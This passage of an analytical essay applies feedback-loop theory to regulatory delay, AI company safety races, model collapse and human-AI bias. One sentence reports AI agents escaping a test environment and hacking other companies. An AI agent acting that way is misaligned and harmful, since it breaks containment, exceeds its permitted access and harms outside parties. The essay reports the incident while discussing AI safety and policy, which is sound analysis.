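Control engineers explain the upper boundary by timing. When a room's temperature swings regularly above and below the target, cooling that arrives half a cycle late reaches the room when it is already too cold and makes it colder. At that frequency, the balancing loop acts as a reinforcing loop, and the swings grow if the gain is above 1.

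The delay itself needs to cover only a quarter of the cycle, so a full cycle at the upper boundary lasts exactly four delays. The other quarter-cycle of lag arises because cooling is a flow and the heat in the room is a stock, and in a regular cycle a stock peaks a quarter of a cycle after its flow. Together, the two lags make half a cycle. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the four-delay result for roots that correct their direction of growth.

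Stability depends only on the product kτ, so doubling the strength of a correction is as destabilising as doubling its delay. Afzali's *When the Past Shapes the Present* gives the example of a hospital that reacts aggressively to two-day-old capacity figures, which makes it more prone to swings than one that reacts more weakly and quickly.

An immediate drain lets the loop stay stable under longer delays. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, cites a theorem by Hayes showing that no delay can destabilise the loop if the drain is stronger than the delayed correction. If the drain is half as strong as the correction, the loop can stay stable with a delay about 54% longer than it could without a drain.

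Bernard also proved that a loop with varying delays is stable whenever it would be stable with every delay equal to the average. So 1.57 is a cautious limit for institutions, whose response times usually vary. But a loop with varying delays can still overshoot. When the delays follow an exponential distribution, a common pattern, Haskovec gives a limit for a smooth return of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a fixed delay.

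### Forgetting corrections that are already on the way

People can create these swings even when nothing outside fluctuates. The standard demonstration is the beer distribution game, which Sterman used as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next and waits at least three or four weeks for it to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, but only the retailer sees this change.

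Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 MIT students and business executives. The single step in demand set off a cycle of about 21 weeks. Players ran out of beer, ordered far too much and then had to store it. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only information available to the players.

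The main cause was that players mostly ignored beer they had ordered but not yet received. On average, they gave it about a third of the weight they gave to beer in stock. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. One factory manager ignored pending orders completely and ordered two-thirds of the apparent shortage every week. The manager's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases, while its customer was ordering only about five a week.

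The best version of the rule corrected the entire shortage every week but also counted every pending order, so strong corrections were not the problem in themselves. The swings persisted in a similar game, reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), even though all the players knew how likely each level of demand was.

Legislators can make the same mistake with laws they have passed that have not yet taken effect. If they judge these laws by the latest incidents, they will conclude that the laws have failed and pass more. They may also misread the cause. Most of Sterman's players blamed customers for swings the players themselves had created, and some refused to believe the real demand figures.

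### A brake fast enough for a fast loop

On 6 May 2010, in what is known as the flash crash, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Part of the cause was a reinforcing loop between trading volume and selling. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how a fund's program sold E-Minis, contracts on an index of large American companies. Each minute, it sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

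The program's rule was far too weak to produce runaway selling on its own. Because the program sold 9% of trading volume, each contract it sold had to lead to about 11 contracts of trading for its next sale to be as large as its last. High-frequency traders could generate that much trading by passing the same contracts back and forth. The loop's strength therefore depended on how the programs interacted, and testing the selling program alone would not have revealed it.

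At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but according to IFM (2011) the exchange did not execute any. Buyers returned and prices began to rise. The timing alone doesn't prove that the pause worked, because prices had to turn at some point. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* provides better evidence. It reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m. as prices recovered, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

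The pause in E-Mini trading did not prevent a second crisis, in individual shares, that began at about the same time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. This seems right, because a short pause helps when the loop itself is driving prices down but can't remove a real reason to sell.

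*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops between AI agents as a source of risk and recommends learning from financial regulation. A company could copy the exchange's approach for agents on its own servers by stopping them automatically when their activity passes a set level. Doing this for AI development as a whole would be much harder. The exchange could measure its trigger within seconds, and it controlled the only market for the contract.

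### Whether incidents lead to rules in time

The argument that incidents will prompt regulation in time depends on how much changes while the government responds. METR's November 2026 estimate is that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over 24 months that makes 24/3.6, or 6.7, doublings, which is roughly a hundredfold increase:

| Response lag | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
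|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

A hundredfold rise in time horizon means that a model which could complete a one-day task half the time can now complete a 100-day task half the time. Harm could grow much more slowly than capability, because it also depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and whether defenders have equally good AI.

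Harm could also stay near zero and then jump. Suppose a dangerous project takes an expert 30 working days, and today's models can manage one-day tasks. At the current pace, they would reach 30-day tasks in about 18 months. Until models got close to that level, there might be no incidents of this kind, and a government that waited for one would not have started to respond.

Several American states have begun to shorten the first part of the lag. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Growth over the 12-day difference between these reporting windows is only about 8%, even at the faster pace.

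The slow part comes later, when a government has to decide what to do and put it into effect. Illinois signed its frontier AI law in July 2026 but will require independent audits only from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). That gap of about 18 months allows 32-fold growth. The audits then have to find a problem, and someone has to act on it. Faster reports help most where an agency already has the power to respond. Saving 12 days on a report makes little difference if the agency needs a new law first.

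These laws are also evidence against part of the pessimistic argument, since the states passed them without waiting for an AI catastrophe. Lawmakers can anticipate a danger and start making rules long before the first serious incident.

### A simulation of pausing AI

A 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field, tried to simulate this loop. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a model with three layers. In the bottom layer, AI capabilities help produce further capabilities. In the middle layer, those capabilities cause present and future harms. In the top layer, public anger, activism and industry lobbying affect regulation, which limits capabilities. Safety research forms another balancing loop, but the research gets harder as AI becomes more powerful.

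The main finding is that the path from new capabilities to regulation has many steps, each of which adds a delay and loses some of the pressure to act. If each of five steps passed on 80% of the pressure, only about a third of it would reach the end. WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that transparency laws could matter more than they appear to, because they could speed up the government's response. They consider it even more important to amplify the response, for example through politicians who do more than voters demand.

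The simulation is weak evidence for these conclusions. The team adjusted the model's logic when its results seemed implausible, so plausible results are partly built in. The team has not yet tested how much the results change under different assumptions. Most quantities run from 0 to 1, with full artificial general intelligence at 1, which makes them hard to compare with data. The model also treats incidents as a smooth average, although a single disaster can change politics suddenly. WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and treat the output mainly as a check on their reasoning.

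They also built a smaller model that is easier to examine. In it, a limiter such as regulation lags behind AI capacity, and the gap between them strengthens the limiter. Capacity levels off if the limiter strengthens faster than capacity accelerates, and grows exponentially if the limiter responds more slowly. They report that everything else affects only the timing and the final level.

This is true only if the limiter responds immediately. The simplest equation that gives their results is dG/dt = aG − cG, where G is the gap, a is the growth rate of capacity and c is the strength of the response. If regulation responds to the gap as it was τ months ago, the equation becomes

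dG/dt = a·G(t) − c·G(t−τ)

Hayes's theorem covers this case too. The gap closes only if c is larger than a and the delay is shorter than arccos(a/c)/√(c² − a²):

| Strength of response (c/a) | Longest workable delay if capacity doubles every 3.6 months | Longest workable delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.6 months | 8.9 months |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 4 | 1.8 months | 3.4 months |

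If the delay is four months and capacity doubles every 3.6 months, a response with a strength of 1.2 closes the gap, but a strength of 2 makes the gap swing more and more widely between rules that are much too loose and much too strict. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about institutions in general, that a stabilising response can cause instability if it comes too late.

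No response of this kind works if the delay is longer than 1/a, which is 5.2 months at the faster pace. With a delay of 24 months, a response of strength 1.2 lengthens the gap's doubling time only from 3.60 to 3.65 months, because it is based on the gap 24 months earlier, which has since grown about a hundredfold. Even a response of strength 4 lengthens the doubling time only to 3.8 months.

The team's preference for a stronger response is therefore right when c is below a, because a shorter delay can't make up for a response that is too weak. When c is above a, a faster response always helps in this model, but a stronger one with the same delay can make a loop that would have settled swing more and more widely. Nobody has measured c for AI regulation, so it is unclear which case applies.

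Governments can aim a rule at the capabilities they expect when it takes effect, rather than respond in proportion to an old gap. The rule's success depends on the accuracy of their forecast. They can also halt development completely, which would stop growth whenever the halt began. After a 24-month delay, however, growth would stop at a level about a hundred times as high as without the delay, and a halt could not recall models that people had already downloaded. To act sooner, a legislature could authorise an agency in advance to stop the release of any model that fails a specified test, much as the exchange had set its trigger before the crash.

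## Judging loops between rivals: AI races

If governments respond too slowly, it matters whether AI companies would slow down on their own. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

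Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe the resulting rounds of safety cuts as a ratchet that stops only when no team gains by cutting further. By then the danger may be very high.

Experts take the argument seriously. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if no one took extra precautions. But such an estimate doesn't show how strongly rivals react to one another.

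### Richardson's equations

The standard model of such a loop comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. (George Richardson, the critic of causal loop diagrams, is a different person.) If x and y are the arms of two countries, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent each side's reasons to arm regardless of what its rival does.

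In an AI race, x and y could be the percentage points by which two companies have cut their safety budgets. Restraint would then come from failed products, lawsuits and resignations.

If y stays fixed, x stops changing when ax = ky + g. One extra point of cuts by the second company therefore leads the first to cut k/a more points in the end. In the same way, one extra point by the first leads the second to cut l/b more. One trip round the loop returns

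(k/a) × (l/b) = kl/ab

This is the gain, so the race runs away if kl is larger than ab. The same condition holds when both companies adjust at the same time. If their cuts grow together as e^(rt), then (r + a)(r + b) = kl. The left side equals ab when r is zero and rises with r, so r can be positive only if kl is larger than ab.

Suppose restraint is 0.6 a year on both sides, and each company has its own reasons to cut one point a year. Without a rival, it would stop at 1/0.6, or 1.7 points. With a rival, starting from no cuts:

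| Reaction on both sides | Gain | Cut after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.8 points | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 2.2 points | 17 | 64 | the whole budget, after 24 years |

Even in the race that settles, each company cuts six times as much as it would alone. After two years, that race looks much like the one that escalates.

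The loop also works in the other direction. If the first company in the race that settles gives up its own reasons to cut, its cuts fall from 10 points to 4.5, and its rival's fall from 10 to 5.5, although the rival's own aims have not changed. Anthropic's chief executive hopes for something similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

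A third company can turn a stable race into a runaway one. If each company reacts with a strength of 0.5 to each of two rivals, its total reaction is 1.0 against a restraint of 0.6, so the cuts escalate even though any two of the companies alone would have settled. But if each company reacts only to whichever rival has cut most, adding a third doesn't change the threshold.

### How the model has done on real arms races

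Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support. The economist Ron Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that this support is weak, because exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, or from both sides responding to a third. Two companies that each grow by 50% a year for their own reasons would produce matching curves even if k and l were both zero.

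Richardson's model did poorly in most later tests. Around 1980, researchers commonly treated twelve pairs of spending series as arms races, but in most pairs each side's spending was statistically independent of the other's. Richardson's equations didn't fit the remaining pairs either. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' spending moved together over the long run, but not in the way the model predicts. The evidence from India and Pakistan was more favorable. Their spending fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

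These failures are only moderate evidence against reaction, because the tests depend on many choices, including how to measure arms and how long a response takes. Ron Smith points out that these choices also let researchers keep searching until they find a version of the test that confirms what they already believed. The meaning of a is also uncertain, because the equation looks the same whether a is the burden of arms, the speed at which a country moves towards a target or bureaucratic inertia. An estimate of k or l for AI companies would face all of these problems, with far fewer years of data.

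### When rivals look ahead

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game models instead assume that rivals choose the best response to what they expect others to do.

The simplest model of an AI race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. Each side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Since safety work slows capability, both sides cut safety work to the minimum. But ψ doesn't affect this result, because neither side controls its rival's capability. Each would cut safety work just as far if ψ were zero, or if its rival stopped completely.

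A prisoner's dilemma of this kind is therefore not a feedback loop. In Richardson's terms, k and l are zero and g and h are large. One company's restraint would not spread to the others, and only a binding agreement or different incentives would help.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals do affect one another. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

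If no team knows any capabilities, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity e or the number of teams n rises.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster:

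| What each team knows | µ = 1, 2 teams | µ = 1, 5 teams | µ = 4, 2 teams | µ = 4, 5 teams | µ = 10, 2 teams | µ = 10, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

More rivals usually raise the risk, but five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own capability and µ is 10. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind, which is more likely with five teams.

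Information about capabilities also usually raises the risk. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are published.

These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. Public information is then safer than private information unless small leads nearly decide the race. Rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those who discover they are close. Ignorance can also drive a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

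In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), splitting the same resources among more firms raises the risk, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

In all of these models, rivals choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the leading firm gets too far ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

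Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The models differ on the effect of information partly because they give rivals different chances to act on it. When teams choose only once, a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety, whereas in a long race a firm profits less from speeding up if its rival can see this and respond.

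### The 2026 race experiment

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the decisions of 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each participant ran an imaginary company. In every round, choosing "Safe" moved it forward one step, while "Unsafe" moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, after nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead won 100 points, or 50 each for a tie, while a single round earned at most 2.4. But a winner could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

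The researchers had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The prize may explain why the first one failed. Against a rival who always plays Safe, someone who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the whole prize instead of half. This earns about 103 points on average when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. People did play Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was 10%, but the researchers added that group later.

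The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after these predictions failed:

- **The opponent's last move.** For someone who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play overall, the factor was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).
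- **Falling behind.** When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For people who had just played Unsafe, the estimate pointed the other way.
- **The first round.** People who started with Unsafe had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of playing it later. This could be a spiral that began early or just a difference between people.

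The title therefore overstates the evidence, which is somewhat stronger for an effect of the opponent's behaviour than for an effect of falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of races between states, even finds that a laggard with low capability avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

Taken at face value, the responses also imply a weak loop. If one player's Unsafe move raises the chance of an Unsafe reply by 15 percentage points, and the first player reacts to that reply in the same way, only about 2% of the original change comes back (0.15 × 0.15). If the two players always copied each other, all of it would come back, a gain of 1. Lasting effects of race position would add to the 2%. The experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less safe, because everyone had a rival.

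In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But models that knew the rules could still lose track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about companies.

### Telling reaction from parallel ambition

Recent events at AI companies are hard to interpret. OpenAI paused model training in 2026 after its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The company was restraining itself because of problems its own work caused, which corresponds to the term a in Richardson's equation. The pause is not evidence about k, which measures how strongly a company reacts to its rivals.

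*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower progress in September and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. One company's restraint may have spread to the others, but all three had also seen the same rapid progress in AI, which could explain their agreement. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a shared commercial motive, since a costly race to build the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch. It is also much easier to endorse slower progress than to delay a model.

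Better evidence would come from an event that directly affects only one company, such as a data-centre failure that delays its next model. If its rivals then tested their own models for longer than planned, and cut testing short when a competitor released something early, they would be reacting to each other. Researchers would need dated records of planned and actual testing time, computing power for safety research and exceptions to safety rules. They could then estimate the gain without estimating k and a separately. If ten fewer days of testing at either company led to five fewer at the other, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

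### Weakening the loop

Liability for harm raises the companies' restraint, a and b. In the example that escalates, with reactions of 0.7, the race settles if both companies' restraint rises above 0.7. If only one company faces stricter liability, its restraint has to exceed 0.82. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is easier when firms bear more of the losses that a disaster would cause to society. But in the experiment, raising the maximum private risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect when the prize was large, which is some reason for caution.

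A promise not to match a rival's cuts lowers k or l. If one company lowers its reaction from 0.7 to 0.5, the gain falls to 0.97. This is below the threshold, but the loop still amplifies the cuts so much that both companies eventually cut their whole safety budgets. If the company stops reacting completely, its cuts settle at 1.7 points and its rival's at 3.6. Richardson's equations leave out the outcome the petition's signatories fear, that the careful company loses the race.

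An agreement can limit x and y directly, which also gives each company less to react to. But competition law may hinder such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that companies may avoid working together on safety, even when this is clearly beneficial, because they risk antitrust scrutiny.

Verification matters because companies react to what they believe about their rivals. If each overestimates how much the other has cut safety, both feel pressure to cut more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Checking only released models would leave the delay in detection that makes cheating worthwhile.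 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the proposals in Amodei's November essay. These evaluators would have access like an employee's, so they could see unreleased models. They could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreement without telling its rivals how close they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that information makes the leader cut safety.

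## Running the loop in an experiment

Much of the evidence so far concerns single links. The gain of the race loop, for example, was calculated by multiplying two reactions. This method works only if the estimates are precise. Suppose a loop has three links, each with a measured strength of 1 and a possible error of 10%. The gain could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.33, so the loop could fade or run away. The links may also change once the loop is running, because after a few rounds they receive inputs that nobody tested.

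Researchers can avoid both problems by feeding the output of each round into the next, as in the proposed test of AI research on a fixed set of chips. The test should run for several rounds and include a control group without the feedback, since things can get worse for other reasons. Its inputs at each round should also resemble those in the real world, because meeting this requirement reversed the result in the best-studied AI loop.

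### Models that learn from other models

AI companies train language models largely on text from the web, and language models now write some of that text. Each generation of models could therefore learn the errors of the last, add its own and pass them all on. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations instead of the articles, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles and began to produce text that the first model would never have written. In a second version, each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.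 Performance fell only slightly, although these models also made twice as many passes through their data.

Rare things disappear first because a sample can miss them by chance. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, and each new model learns only from the previous model's documents, no later model can mention the disease. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this process goes on long enough, every document ends up the same.

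Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed one assumption. They trained sequences of small language models from scratch on short children's stories. In one group, each model's stories replaced the previous training data. In the other, the researchers added the new stories to everything that came before. With replacement, the error on the original stories rose over the rounds. With accumulation, it stayed the same or fell, for every model size they tried. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here only means the data that came first.)

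Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. As a control, the researchers replaced all the data each round but let the new dataset grow as fast as the accumulated one. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. The results for images were less clear. A model that generated faces got slowly worse even with accumulation, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

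### Why the error grows in one design and levels off in the other

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression to explain the difference. In its simplest form, this means fitting a straight line to noisy data. The first model's estimate of the slope, w₁, differs from the true slope, w, by a random error, e₁. The first model then generates new data with fresh noise, and the second model fits a line to those data.

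If the new data replace the old, each model starts from the previous model's slope and adds an error of its own:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up. After n rounds, the squared error is n times that of the first model.

If the data accumulate, there are n equally large batches after n rounds. The earlier batches together give a slope of wₙ₋₁, and the newest batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The fit to all the data is the average over the batches:

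wₙ = ((n−1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)/n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The new error now has a weight of only 1/n, so its square has a weight of 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the control with a growing dataset, the new squared error shrinks only to 1/n, so the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

| Rounds | All data replaced | All data replaced, growing dataset | All data kept |
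|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In all three designs, an old error passes to the next model at full size, which is a gain of exactly 1. Keeping the old data makes each new error smaller but never repairs an old one.

Fresh human data can repair errors. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. In each round, a share α of its data is new human text and the rest comes from the previous model. For large datasets, the squared error R follows

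Rₙ = R₀ + (1−α)²Rₙ₋₁

where R₀ is the error of a model that learns only from human text. The gain is (1−α)², which is below the threshold for runaway whenever there is any fresh human text at all. If half the data are human, the error settles at 1.3 times R₀. At 10% it settles at 5.3 times R₀, and at 1% at 50 times. These figures assume that every round uses the same amount of data. If the datasets keep growing without limit, the error shrinks towards zero, so the models improve even though most of their data may be synthetic.

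### Which design resembles practice

The replacement design is the least realistic of these. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. That is hard to dispute, though it isn't an independent assessment, because Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments.

Fresh human text is also still common. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. If a developer trained on a random sample of pages, and all the text on those 24% came straight from the previous model, the error in Bakshi and Chakraborty's equation would settle only 6% above R₀. If the trend continued, half of all pages would contain AI text before the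 end of 2029, and the error would then settle 33% above R₀.

Developers, however, filter the web rather than sample it at random, and AI text is less common on the most widely linked sites (12%) than on the least linked ones (27%). They also produce synthetic text deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies ways of rephrasing web pages into new training documents. A rephrased page still has a source outside the model, unlike the free continuations in the first experiment. Models also learn from one another, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that collapse in a network of models depends on whether unstable models contaminate the others' data.

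Some researchers remain much more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as model collapse, for which Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. The 0.1% result is about whether more data keeps helping, so it can be true even if errors don't build up from round to round.

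The loss of rare material is a more serious concern. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to disappear even under realistic conditions, though they can't say how much or how fast. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), a dataset of 50,000 passages per generation slowed the growth of the models' biases but didn't stop it. The rapid progress METR measures is little reassurance, because a model can get better at most tasks while losing rare knowledge, and there is no comparison group of equally large models trained without AI text.

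### Bias passed between people and AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested a loop that includes people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task, answering each time before they saw the AI's answer. They chose "more sad" in 50% of their answers before they had seen any of the AI's, then in 56% on average once they were seeing them, and in 61% in the last block of trials. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

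The same procedure with people in place of the AI had almost no effect. People who had seen the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time. A third group, who saw their answers, went only from 50.6% to 51.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. Part of the difference between the AI and human versions came from who people believed had given the answers. When the researchers presented the human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" choices rose from 49% to 55% over the session. It rose by about as much when they presented the AI's answers as a person's.

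A bias of 3 points thus led to a shift of about 6, a gain of 2. But the loop ran only once, because the researchers never retrained the AI on the answers of the people it had influenced. The "snowball effect" in the paper's summary is therefore a prediction, and there are reasons to doubt that the gain would stay at 2. The first group's bias shrank with practice, from 7 points in the first block to 2 in the later ones. The AI's amplification also depended on how noisy its training data were. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias, its own bias was exactly 3 points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, it chose "more sad" every time. The participants' answers were only 63% accurate, so the loop may be much weaker in tasks that people usually get right.

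The link from AI to people was also weaker in a second task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up. With a link that weak, the AI would have to amplify people's bias five- to twelvefold to keep the loop going. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

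Useful knowledge can also pass along such a chain. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) followed several generations of participants who learned from earlier ones. Groups whose chain had included an AI earned about 405 points more than all-human groups in the first generation after it, and 229 more in the fourth. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) isolates the feedback more cleanly, though only among AI agents. In several separate "worlds", earlier agents' recommendations influence later choices. The models and options are the same in every world, so if different options win, their quality can't be the reason.

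Outside the laboratory, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after the release of ChatGPT, whereas it should have risen if people were absorbing the models' biases. This is only weak evidence against a strong loop, because forecasters may also have faced different kinds of questions in the later period.

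### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers discover crime only where they go, so the records may come to reflect where officers patrol more than where crime happens. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this loop as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

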